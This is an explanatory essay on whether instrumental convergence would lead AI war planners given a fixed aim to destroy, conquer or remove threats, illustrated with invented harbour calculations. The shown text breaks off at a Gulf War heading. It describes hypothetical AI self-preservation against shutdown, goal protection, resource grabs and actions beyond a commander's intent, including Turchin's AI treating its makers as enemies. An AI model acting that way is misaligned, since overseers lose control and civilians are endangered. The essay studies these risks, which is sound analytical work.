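# Instrumental convergence and military objectives: would an AI planner given a fixed war aim seek to destroy, conquer and remove threats?

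## What is an AI war planner, and what does instrumental convergence claim?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and avoiding interference. Its first proponents were writing about AI in general, and their examples were chess robots and paperclips. Applied to war, the thesis implies that a machine planning for almost any aim would have reason to destroy the enemy's forces, take territory and resources, and remove threats to the mission, even if its government had asked for something much smaller. How far this is true depends a good deal on the kind of machine and the goal its users give it.

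### The planner and its objective

An AI planner is a system that compares possible military plans by their predicted effect on an objective and recommends or carries out one of them. A plan, which soldiers call a course of action, covers everything from the first order to what the force does if the enemy hits back. In war, the natural choice of objective is the war aim, the result a government wants from the use of force.

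An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with something else. For a student who wants to be a doctor, passing chemistry is an instrumental goal. For the planner, the war aim functions as a final goal, because the planner has no further goal to check it against. A government's war aims, by contrast, nearly always serve some other purpose, such as keeping an alliance, protecting a trade route or winning the next election, and the government can drop an aim that no longer serves that purpose.

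In an invented case, a state has ten missile batteries on its mainland, within range of a harbour on a neighbouring island. A commander allied with the island must keep the harbour open for 60 days and gives an AI planner only that objective. The planner can consider escorting ships in, placing interceptors around the docks, repairing the quays at night, leaving time for diplomats to arrange a pause, bombing some or all of the batteries, or landing troops on the coast where they stand. The commander also wants several things that the objective leaves out. The war should not spread, and civilians who live near the batteries should survive it. On day 61, there should still be ships and interceptors for other duties, and someone on the other side with the authority to agree to peace. If the government at home changes its mind on day 20, the operation should stop. A human staff officer would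 assume most of this without being told. The planner will respect it only if somebody wrote it into the objective, set it as a limit on the plans, or trained the system in a way that happened to instil it.

No plan has a certain result, so the planner also needs a way to compare gambles. The standard tool is expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better, and the expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the plan makes each outcome:

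EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

Suppose a supply program is designed to maximize the expected number of tonnes delivered. One road gives a 90 percent chance of delivering 100 tonnes and a 10 percent chance of losing the convoy, for an expected 90 tonnes. A longer road delivers 80 tonnes for certain. The program picks the first road, even though drivers may die on it, because it assigns no value to their lives.

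### The thesis in its first forms

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward an early version of the instrumental convergence claim in 2008, at a workshop where the roboticist Ron Arkin had just spoken on the ethics of military robots. Arkin had suggested that some listeners might be wishing for chess machines instead. Omohundro replied that even chess robots could do harm, according to the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He reasoned that if a robot's utility function counts the chess games it wins, any action that lets people switch it off scores very low, because it would win no more games. The robot will therefore act to prevent it. More computing power and energy would improve its chess, so it will acquire them, and its utility function includes no penalty for taking them from others. It will also protect its goal, because it would win less chess in future if somebody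 changed the goal to checkers. The robot would do all this without anyone having programmed it to survive or to be greedy. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the self-protection part by saying that a machine with the goal of good chess should try to keep itself from being turned off, and complained that very smart people still argued with this.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for a designer to counteract them. In the talk, he was pessimistic about the cruder ways of doing so, at least for the drive to self-improvement, because a sufficiently intelligent system would treat a barrier as a problem to solve. This claim applies to very capable systems and assumes that the barrier is outside the objective. A designer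 could also make respecting the barrier part of the objective.

Omohundro argued that machines would maximise expected utility by citing a theorem from economics, according to which an agent either behaves as if it did so or leaves itself open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up any better off by its own preferences. Adversaries have a motive to find such faults and profit from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is less convinced by a related argument about inconsistent beliefs, because an agent that expects no cunning bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being somewhat incoherent. A war planner can rely on this less, since its enemy is looking for such openings. But Omohundro himself noted that competition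 creates pressure to fix only the faults that competitors are currently exploiting. To argue for a perfect maximiser, he had to assume a machine that inspects and rewrites itself, which is a much larger assumption than a clever planning tool.

Bostrom's paper contains the formulation that most later writers use. He begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so that a brilliant machine might care about nothing except the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis then says that one can predict something about such a machine anyway. Certain instrumental values would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

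- self-preservation, because an agent that is still around later can do more for a goal that lies in the future;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, since it will hardly work for them after losing them;
- cognitive enhancement, or better reasoning and information;
- technological perfection, which is finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values;
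- resource acquisition, since matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project.

Bostrom's most instructive example is an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. An agent that maximises expected utility can never be quite sure that it has made 32 good ones, so even after finishing this small task it may keep counting and testing them, collecting more resources to run the tests. Bostrom says it would continue only if using the extra resources has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected utility. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, so a small penalty for each extra test would make the agent stop quite early.

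An AI system can pursue instrumental goals without feeling an urge. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for that reason, and pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to fill in a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do it. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, draws on Aristotle to reach a similar conclusion. Fourie argues that an AI system is an artefact whose ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment. Once somebody gives it an end to pursue over a long horizon in a particular environment, certain enabling conditions become necessary for reaching that end. This fits a war planner, which gets its end from a commander and operates in a particular theatre. If keeping a harbour open requires radar coverage or fuel, the planner needs them regardless of its internal states.

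Bostrom's list explicitly includes only one of the three wartime behaviours, taking resources. Removing threats appears in his conclusion, where he writes that a pi-calculating superintelligence would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. Destroying enemy capabilities appears in neither place, since a machine that computes pi has no enemy. In a war, this behaviour would have to follow from the aim and the situation. This makes the military version easier to believe in one respect, because someone is trying to stop the mission, but also less general, because it can no longer rely on what is useful for nearly any goal.

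Bostrom's caveats matter especially in war. His boldest claims concern a "singleton", a superintelligence without serious rivals, that can acquire resources easily. He writes that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to do so easily, or for agents competing with others of similar power. He describes the strategic complications of such competition, which includes war between states, as not yet fully understood. He also claims only that an instrumental value is useful for the goal, which is weaker than claiming that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. So the thesis alone does not imply that the harbour planner would cross to the mainland. That conclusion requires five further premises about the planner, its objective and its situation.

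### What armed forces use and test

"AI planning" can refer to three different jobs. Drafting software writes courses of action for staff to review and revise. Ranking software scores plans against an objective and orders them by score. An executing planner would choose a plan and carry it out, with authority over forces or networks. Software that only drafts is not a planner in the sense above, because it need not compare courses of action by their predicted effects.

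The best-documented cases are American, and many involve drafting plans. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 in which an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, with a viability rating of 97 percent. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. The comparison favors the AI system because a single vendor had cleaned and translated the data before the software received the problem, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The viability rating measured only whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force, not whether it went further than its purpose required.

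COA-GPT, an experimental tool from the US Army's research laboratory, drafts options and compares them, so it at least helps with ranking. The Army tried it at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, an official account, reports that its programme manager, Amar Marathe, called communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle. The team's partial answer is to let officers draw on a shared map. The harbour commander has the same difficulty, and a map can show where the harbour is more easily than how much war the government will tolerate.

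Militaries used optimising software before language models existed. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool in the late 1980s to optimise the transport of people and supplies, and that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. A newer aim is to score whole operations. Scale AI, a contractor, says in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) that the agents in its Thunderforge project will run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action and give commanders a "probability-weighted analysis". The company is describing its own product, but the method it describes is close to calculating expected utility.

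The largest programme is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. Its agents analyse operational data and recommend courses of action while people keep supervisory roles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, and the first uses include military decision-making and predictive targeting. Recommending a course of action implies comparing options, so the agents do at least some ranking. The programme is run by the Pentagon's chief AI office, which was renamed the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that existing programmes continue.

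Execution has gone furthest in cyber operations. US Army Cyber Command, whose missions include attack as well as defence, is training agents for jobs such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that all of this work still has "a human in the loop", meaning that a person checks it, and that the command will give the agents more freedom step by step as they prove themselves. TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* quotes him as saying that the command has not turned any agents loose "to assume risk on their own behalf". Some officers and commentators want to move faster. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, whose working example is a hobby project, proposes agents that pursue a commander's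 intent even when they have lost contact with him. Such an agent would be an executing planner in the full sense.

The argument from instrumental convergence is mainly about executing planners, since only they could seize something or resist a shutdown by their own action. It applies more weakly to ranking planners. A program that chooses among ten plans can only return one of the ten, and a person has to accept it. But if its score counts only days of open harbour, it will put the most destructive plan first whenever that plan scores best, without any wish to survive or any ability to act. The argument applies even less to drafting software. Such software may propose an invasion because its training texts are full of invasions, but that would be a different problem from instrumental convergence. These distinctions also answer part of the complaint in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The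 fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University that reads Omohundro as describing the kind of AI that already exists. His claim was about what systems would converge on once they became powerful enough.

The difference between an AI that ranks plans and one that executes them can be smaller in practice than in theory. During the American operation against Iran in March 2026, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop (*How the military is using AI in war*). That is about one target every minute and a half, around the clock, though many officers may share the work. The figure covers targets rather than whole plans, and the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using AI. But a commander who always accepts the top-ranked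 plan for lack of time gives the ranking software most of the powers of an executing planner, even if nobody decided to do so.

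## How does the argument run from a fixed war aim to destruction, conquest and the removal of threats?

To argue from "keep the harbour open for 60 days" to wrecked batteries and an occupied coast, one has to assume five things:

- the agency premise: the planner chooses whole plans by their predicted effect on its objective;
- the maximising premise: any increase in the objective counts for the planner, however small, and no level is good enough;
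- the omission premise: the objective leaves out or underweights other things the commander values, such as avoiding a wider war;
- the usefulness premise: the best plan that includes the subgoal does better on the objective than the best plan without it, after everyone has reacted and within the time that counts;
- the reach premise: the planner has, or can obtain, the forces, authority and time to pursue the subgoal.

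A subgoal here is any one of three wartime behaviours: destroying enemy capabilities, taking territory and resources, or removing threats to the mission. The premises must hold for each separately. For example, bombing the batteries may be worthwhile even if landing troops beside them is not.

### How the conclusion follows

Take the bombing. The reach premise puts the bombing plans among those the planner can use. If J stands for the expected number of days on which the harbour is open, the usefulness premise then says:

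max J(plans with bombing) > max J(plans without bombing)

Under the agency premise, the planner compares plans by their J, and under the maximising premise it picks the plan with the highest J, even if that plan is better by only a few hours. So the chosen plan includes bombing, although nobody asked for an attack on the mainland.

So far, the argument shows only that the planner would pursue this subgoal. The commander might be content with that, since a human staff could have picked the same plan. The omission premise is needed to show that the planner would go further than its commander would accept. If J counted everything the commander cares about, in the right proportions, the plan with the highest J would be the one the commander likes best, with or without bombing. Since J counts only open days, the planner will give up any amount of civilian safety, or of the fleet's strength on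 day 61, for a gain in open days. The objective must also omit something that the subgoal damages; leaving out the colour of the tugboats, for example, does no harm.

A small gap separates the usefulness premise, which concerns what would really happen, from the agency premise, which concerns what the planner predicts. A planner that underestimates the neighbour's response may choose bombing even though it will leave the planner with fewer open days. Better planners should make fewer of these ordinary errors. The argument from instrumental convergence is supposed to get stronger as planners improve, so it depends on forecasts that are roughly right.

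The agency premise is close to what Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls agentic planning. A system plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. Carlsmith counts the chess program AlphaZero as an agentic planner, but not a thermostat. He also excludes a system that writes out a plan when asked but does not choose its output to promote an objective, which rules out most drafting software. A system that can only answer questions may still qualify. He does not require the agent to maximise expected utility, so the maximising premise is a separate assumption. A planner could choose plans by their predicted effects but stop at the first one that looks good enough, so it might never consider a slightly better plan that involves bombing.

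Several programs can also act together as one planner. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with one system that generates plans, one that predicts their effect on earnings, one that predicts whether a panel of judges would call them legal and ethical, and one that divides the work into tasks. None of these systems pursues earnings on its own, but the combination does. A military headquarters could assemble something similar from a drafting tool, a war simulator and software that writes orders. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build agentic planners, and he includes military goals among those for which this kind of planning is useful. He cautions that his reasoning could be wrong, because people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a machine will need for a task that humans do by planning.

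An AI system's reach is distinct from its cleverness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how catastrophic AI failures might come about, separates a system's capability from its autonomy, its access to the outside world, its persistence over time and its strategic competence (its ability to act well when others respond). According to the paper, the same model can carry quite different risks in an isolated test and in a deployment with tools, and even a text-only system has indirect influence if people rely on its advice. A ranking planner therefore has reach through the officers who accept its recommendations. The premise includes the words "can obtain" because a harbour planner without landing craft might begin its plan by requesting some from another command.

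### Why the best plan can leave out a helpful subgoal

Bostrom's version of the thesis speaks of things that raise an agent's chances of success. It is natural to read this as a comparison with going without them while everything else stays the same. In a war, everything else rarely does. Aircraft that bomb the mainland are not escorting ships, and the neighbour will respond to the bombing. Some invented figures for the harbour show how much this matters:

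| Plan | Expected open days out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 |
| Bomb the batteries and do nothing else | 38 |
| Escorts, interceptors and night repairs, no bombing | 51 |
| Bombing, with whatever escorts and interceptors remain | 48 |

Bombing the batteries yields 18 more days than doing nothing. But the best plan with bombing yields only 48 days, while the best plan without it yields 51, because bombing diverts escorts and the neighbour responds by mining the channel. A perfect maximiser would therefore not bomb the batteries. To show that a subgoal belongs in the chosen plan, one has to compare the best plan that includes it with the best plan that doesn't, not just show that the subgoal is better than doing nothing.

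Now suppose that the neighbour has no mines, and the best bombing plan rises to 53 open days. The usefulness premise holds, and the planner attacks the mainland to gain two open days. Suppose also that bombing raises the risk of a wider war from 5 to 25 percent. If the staff had included a penalty of d open days for a wider war in the objective, the bombing plan would score 53 − 0.25d and the other plan 51 − 0.05d. Bombing would score higher whenever d was below 10. If the staff had set the penalty at 5 days, the planner would still have chosen bombing, even though the objective included the wider war. The omission premise therefore covers giving a harm too little weight as well as leaving it out.

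Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes two ways an AI's goals might be wrong enough to be dangerous, which correspond to two errors in this sum. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to a terrible outcome. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the terrible outcome. The harbour planner with d = 5 is a small-scale case of underweighting. Swamping is harder to produce here because the planner can gain at most 60 days. The alternative plan already yields 51, so bombing can never add more than 9, and with these risks any penalty above 45 days would rule it out, however well the raid went. If the aim had no ceiling, such as sinking as much enemy shipping as possible, no fixed penalty would be guaranteed to rule out bombing.

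### Four aims and three subgoals

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false for some systems and settings. One can test it separately for each war aim. The table shows only whether a subgoal would usually help compared with going without it, which is a weaker condition than the usefulness premise.

| War aim | Destroy enemy capabilities | Take territory and resources | Remove threats to the mission |
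|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a harbour | Yes, if the strikes come early enough | Sometimes: holding the coast would deny launch sites | Yes |
| Retake a border district | Yes, against the units holding it | Inside the district, this is the aim itself; beyond it, sometimes | Yes, especially against a counter-attack |
| Protect a convoy | Sometimes; evasion may do as well | Rarely, except at a narrow passage | Yes, though a new route may remove the threat |
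| Free hostages | Often harmful; at most a small, local strike | Hardly, beyond the building for an hour | Only if the captors cannot kill the hostages first |

The argument supports removing threats better than it supports destruction or conquest, partly for a trivial reason. A threat to the mission is whatever could make it fail, so removing it helps almost by definition. Carlsmith similarly concedes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition. The important question for the commander is how the planner removes the threat. A convoy can avoid a submarine attack by sinking the submarine or by sailing 200 miles further north, and a planner whose only aim is the convoy's safety will pick whichever is more likely to bring the ships home.

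Taking territory is the weakest candidate for a convergent goal. In the border district, the government asked for territory, so a plan to take it is no evidence of convergence, and a convoy doesn't need the ground it has already crossed. The case for acquiring resources is a little stronger, because all four missions would go better with more fuel, aircraft and surveillance. The easiest place to get these is often the planner's own side, so a planner with any of the four aims could compete with other commands for drones before it tried to take enemy land.

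Hostage rescue is a hard case for the argument because the aim is to keep the hostages alive, and the captors control whether they survive. Bombing the captors' camp may kill the hostages, and destroying the captors' other bases may provoke them to do the killing. If the government is negotiating, it also needs someone on the other side with the authority to order a release, and that person is likely to be high on any list of threats. A rescue raid does destroy, seize and remove things, but only on the scale of a few guards and a corridor. A good maximiser would limit the three subgoals to about that scale without being told to. The same difficulty appears in milder form wherever the enemy holds something that the aim requires intact, such as a bridge or a dam.

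The four aims show that "almost any war aim" is too strong a claim for both conquest and large-scale destruction. Because they were chosen by hand, they cannot establish what proportion of war aims would favour conquest.

### Useful, pursued, pursued too far

Writers on instrumental convergence often slide between claims of different strength. Thorstad separates three. Goal Realization says that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit says that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit says that they would be likely to do so to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. For the war planner, the three claims become:

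- useful: destroying capabilities, taking territory and resources, and removing threats would each raise the chance of success for a wide range of war aims;
- pursued: AI planners with a wide range of war aims would be likely to include these subgoals in the plans they recommend or carry out;
- pursued to a catastrophic degree: they would be likely to pursue them on a scale that ends in disaster, such as a nuclear war or the permanent loss of human control.

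The table covers only whether destruction, conquest and the removal of threats would help achieve the war aim. To conclude that a planner would pursue them, one has to add the agency, maximising and reach premises and replace "would help" with the comparison of best plans. The omission premise then adds that the planner would go further than the commander would accept. This is still far short of catastrophe, since a planner that bombs ten batteries to gain two days has gone too far but has not endangered humanity.

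Thorstad argues against the catastrophic claim, and he criticizes the theorems about power-seeking as part of that argument. The milder military claim could be true even if he is right, and proving it would not show that AI will disempower everyone. His definition considers what would happen if the agent's pursuit succeeded, so it misses one way that war could lead to catastrophe. A planner that tried to destroy a nuclear power's command posts could cause a disaster by only partly succeeding, if the surviving commanders then fired.

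### A known goal and a hostile opponent

Proponents of the general thesis need it to cover many goals because nobody knows what a future superintelligence would want. Formal versions therefore make claims about an agent whose goals are chosen at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a convergent goal as a ranking of the options that different actions leave open. The ranking is weakly convergent if an agent with a randomly generated utility function, choosing between two actions, is at least as likely to take the one that leads to the higher-ranked options as the other, and strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take it.

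A commander can read the planner's objective and work out what it rewards and which concerns it omits, without having to ask what a random agent would do. This gives a sharper prediction about the harbour but none about hostages. The method works best for software that explicitly computes a score. A trained system may have learned a goal other than the written one, as in an experiment Thorstad recounts, where an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

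In war, the planner also has an opponent who wants it to fail. Carlsmith discusses an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and had no obvious use for the ramps. But the seekers used ramps to get past the hiders' defences, so the hiders learned to lock them away first. This resembles destroying enemy capabilities, a behaviour missing from Bostrom's list, and it arose simply because the hiders had an opponent. The experiment is limited evidence about war. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning the agents did. Locking a ramp also could not provoke a wider conflict, whereas a neighbour under attack can mine the channel or call in an ally. And the neighbour presumably wants its own cities intact, which gives both governments a reason to settle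 that hiders and seekers lack.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger start with an AI that has some goal other than war, possibly a kind one, and argue that it would turn itself into a military power. If its goal is unbounded in space or time, or at least covers the whole surface of the Earth, it will come into conflict with whoever wants something else. Its enemies include its own makers, who might switch it off, as well as nation states, rival AI teams, other AIs and enemies that do not exist yet. It therefore needs whatever weapons will defeat them, and Turchin and Denkenberger count hacking and propaganda as weapons.

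For Turchin and Denkenberger, military power is the subgoal. The harbour planner starts with a military aim, and the dispute is over how far its means will spread. Their argument also does not apply directly to the planner, whose aim is limited to one harbour for 60 days. They do try to connect limited war to total war, citing Clausewitz's distinction between a war to change the enemy's will and a war to crush him. They claim that the two converge because threatening an opponent's existence is the strongest way to affect its will. But the best plan need not apply the strongest pressure. The neighbour might give up the blockade for a trade deal but fight to the end if its survival were at stake.

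### Planners with many values

Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents with several values do not pursue one of them without regard for the rest. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, extends the objection to intelligence in general. He argues that stories of instrumental convergence treat the agent as a "unitary optimizer", whereas evolved creatures have many partly conflicting values that limit one another. In his view, language models have learned a similar mixture from human writing. He argues that a model asked for the most productive paperclip factory would never propose feeding human flesh into it, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

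This example doesn't apply well to war. Bombing missile batteries is an ordinary idea in military writing, so a plausibility filter would allow it. The values in that writing might still moderate the plan, for example by steering the model away from bombing apartment blocks, but they would not reliably keep the plan from extending past the shoreline.

Armed forces may also deliberately build a planner to serve one objective. Heylighen thinks it is a bad idea for a developer to impose a single utility function, partly because the system would look for loopholes and partly because the list of things that might obstruct a goal, from termites to sunspots, is endless. That is a good reason not to build such a planner, but a buyer can ignore it. The endless list is a problem for a machine that tries to remove every possible obstacle, whereas the harbour planner only has to score a few plans against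 ten batteries already on the map. Heylighen accepts that decision software can calculate with numbers when there are few options and criteria, though he doubts that it does much better than an experienced human.

Turchin and Denkenberger offer a more ambitious reply, that a mind with rivals, whatever its mixture of goals, must either lose or temporarily become a maximiser of military success, much as civilians give up their variety and put on uniforms in wartime. Military success is also fairly easy to measure and turn into a score, which is a real temptation for anyone designing a planner. The claim about rivals is weaker, since beating an opponent takes enough force rather than the most force possible, and soldiers still refuse some orders.

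People's restraint in ordinary life does not show that an AI planner would hold back. Carlsmith observes that most people have good reason not to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Some of their restraint comes from the difficulty of getting power, and some from laws and from ethical limits that they accept for their own sake. A planner might leave the mainland alone while strikes require a lot of resources and attack it once they require few, unless something in its objective or training counts against the attack.

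Many values and a single objective can also coexist in one system. A language model might draft twenty plans with decent regard for civilians, and a scoring program might then rank them by open days alone. The model's values would influence which plans were considered, but the score alone would determine which was chosen. The staff could add a component that predicts what a panel of judges would accept, like the one in Carlsmith's example. If it had enough weight to overrule the score, the system would take some of the missing values into account, and the omission premise would be false to that extent.

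## When does destroying enemy capabilities serve a limited war aim?

Of the three wartime subgoals, destruction has the simplest argument for its usefulness, because the mission has an opponent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and will not give way, Tarsney thinks power must be "at least partly rivalrous", because one side can get its outcome only if the other is unable to prevent it. An agent that seeks power then has some reason to take it from others. Tarsney leaves a formal account of when this happens to later work, so his argument suggests why a war planner might destroy enemy capabilities but doesn't prove that it would.

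### What each destroyed battery is worth

The word "partly" is important for the harbour. To hit the docks, the neighbour must have a battery ready, decide to fire it and get a missile past the interceptors. Let p be the chance that any one battery does all of this on a given day, and n the number of batteries left. If the batteries act independently, the chance that at least one of them hits the docks that day is:

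P(hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The values of p below are invented.

| Batteries left | Neighbour fires sparingly (p = 5%) | Neighbour fires all it can (p = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

In each column, destroying more batteries always lowers the chance of a hit. In the right-hand column, destroying the first five lowers it by 22 percentage points, and destroying the last five lowers it by 67. A planner that has reason to start bombing may therefore have even more reason to finish, even if it has no hostility towards the neighbour. This pattern depends on the batteries acting independently. If the neighbour needs several batteries firing together to overwhelm the interceptors, the first few losses could matter most.

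The planner can also lower p. If all ten batteries are firing, adding enough interceptors to cut p from 20 to 2 percent would leave an 18 percent chance of a hit, slightly better than destroying nine batteries. A truce would also lower p by making the neighbour less likely to fire. So rivalry gives the planner a reason to stop the neighbour from closing the harbour during those 60 days, and destruction is one of several ways to do it.

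### Clausewitz on disarming the enemy

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz made the classic case for defeating the enemy completely in *On War*. In Book I, he defines war as an act of force to compel the enemy to do our will, and he argues that the enemy must be disarmed or put in a position where disarmament threatens him. An enemy who can still fight may hold out, hoping that things will improve, and may yet win and dictate terms himself. In Book VIII, Clausewitz writes that the aim of war in conception must always be the overthrow of the enemy.

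Clausewitz holds that a commander can overthrow an enemy without destroying everything, and tells him to look for the "centre of gravity" on which the enemy's whole resistance depends. For Frederick the Great it was his army, in a state torn by internal quarrels it is usually the capital, and in an alliance it is the members' common interest. In 1805 Napoleon held Vienna and two-thirds of the Austrian states, but he got peace only after winning the battle of Austerlitz, even though Hungary was still untouched. By the same reasoning, the harbour planner might do better to hit one radar that serves all ten batteries than to hunt for the launchers. Still, Clausewitz calls destroying the enemy's army the surest way to begin, and he wants the commander to keep striking before the enemy can recover.

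Clausewitz also knew that most wars had not gone like this. Eighteenth-century European rulers typically fought over a province or a fortress, hoping for a moderate advantage to use in peace negotiations. He attributes this largely to their limited means. They paid for their armies out of the treasury, each side knew roughly what the other could afford, and a king who lost his army could not get another. Other powers also resisted any state that grew too fast, and plundering the enemy's country invited reprisals. The French Revolution then brought whole nations into the fighting. The old limits on men and money disappeared, and under Napoleon governments fought until the enemy was powerless.

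On this account, rulers held back mainly because of what they could afford and how others would respond. This counts against the idea that a modest aim will by itself keep a planner moderate. Clausewitz adds that limits that exist only because people do not realise what is possible are hard to restore once broken. Planning software that searches thousands of options could break such a limit by finding an attack that no staff officer had thought of.

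But Clausewitz also argues in Book I that the less we demand of an opponent, the less effort he will make to refuse it. A neighbour that only has to leave one harbour alone for 60 days has less reason to fight to the end than one facing conquest. However, it has to believe that the commander wants nothing more, and weeks of bombing on its mainland would make that harder. The passages on total overthrow may also be a poor guide to Clausewitz's mature view. Bassford (2023), in *Clausewitz's Categories of War and the Supersession of 'Absolute War'*, argues that Clausewitz had moved beyond "absolute war", and that the book published after his death kept an older discussion of it.

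### Schelling on what to leave standing

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes taking something from making someone give it to you. Taking it requires enough strength to overcome the other side. Making someone give it up, which he calls coercion, requires an opponent who has something to lose, understands the demand and believes that complying will spare him. The power to hurt works best "when held in reserve", because once the damage is done, the victim can no longer avoid it by giving in.

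Schelling also says that brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration. The planner could protect the harbour by shooting down missiles without the neighbour's help, but a truce would need the neighbour's government to order the batteries to stop and the crews to obey. If the planner bombs two of the ten batteries, it can still threaten the other eight to press for a truce, but it loses that threat if it bombs all ten at once. The commander could then threaten something else, such as a naval base, but would have no means of pressure left after destroying everything the neighbour values.

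Limited destruction can make a threat believable. Schelling's example is the American war with Mexico in 1847, in which the United States captured Mexico City and traded it for everything it wanted. It did not have to say what it could do to the city, because its army had already shelled Vera Cruz into submission. During that siege, the American general refused to let women and children leave, hoping their presence would help force a surrender. Coercion can therefore be as cruel as destruction. If the planner's objective counts only open days, and the neighbour most wants to protect its cities, the planner has a reason to threaten them.

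A war can also be restrained in some places and ferocious in others. The Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes Schelling's description of the Korean War as "all out" within specific limits on the fighting. Both sides had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had vast reserves of troops that it kept out of the war. So in the same war, the usefulness premise can hold for enemy troops on the battlefield but fail for the enemy's home bases.

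### When destruction costs more than it gains

Retaliation with surviving weapons can cancel the benefit of a raid. Suppose the neighbour has ten batteries but has been firing sparingly, to keep missiles for later or avoid a larger war, and the chance of a hit on the harbour is 40 percent a day. If the planner destroys five batteries, the neighbour expects to lose the rest. It then has little reason to save missiles and fires all it can, which raises the chance of a hit to 67 percent a day. On these figures, the planner has to destroy at least eight batteries to make the harbour safer than it was before the raid.

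This makes a partial raid the worst choice. If the planner expects to miss three or more batteries, it should leave them all alone. If it expects to catch nearly all of them by surprise, it has a reason to strike early and on a large scale. The risk of retaliation can therefore push a good maximiser towards restraint or a massive first strike, depending on how well it can find the targets.

A planner can also destroy the people it needs for a ceasefire. Imagine that 30 days remain and there is an even chance of a truce that would keep the harbour open for all of them. Without a truce, it would be open half the time. The expected number of open days is:

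0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 15 = 22.5

Suppose that a strike on the neighbour's military headquarters would disorganise the batteries enough to keep the harbour open 70 percent of the time, or 21 days, but would leave nobody able to negotiate. The strike would be worthwhile only if it raised that figure above 75 percent. The person who signs a truce must also be able to enforce it. If bombing has cut the line between the capital and the coast, a colonel with two batteries may keep firing under his last orders. Schelling observes that a threat of damage does not work against an unmanned vehicle. It would not work against a battery that fires automatically either, unless someone who can turn it off is still in contact with it.

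Finally, the strikes may use up forces that the mission needs. In the earlier comparison of harbour plans, bombing took aircraft away from escort duty. When the deadline is short, this can make destruction counterproductive even if the bombs hit their targets, because the mission ends before the gains make up for the losses. For example, if ships sail without protection during a 20-day bombing campaign, and the harbour loses 0.3 open days for each day of bombing, it loses 6 open days in total. If it then gains 0.1 open days per day, it regains only 4 over the remaining 40 days of a 60-day mission. The same campaign would break even in an 80-day mission and produce a net gain in a longer one. Clausewitz's eighteenth-century kings had a similar problem. They could not replace their armies, so they were cautious about fighting battles at all.

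### The Gulf War of 1991

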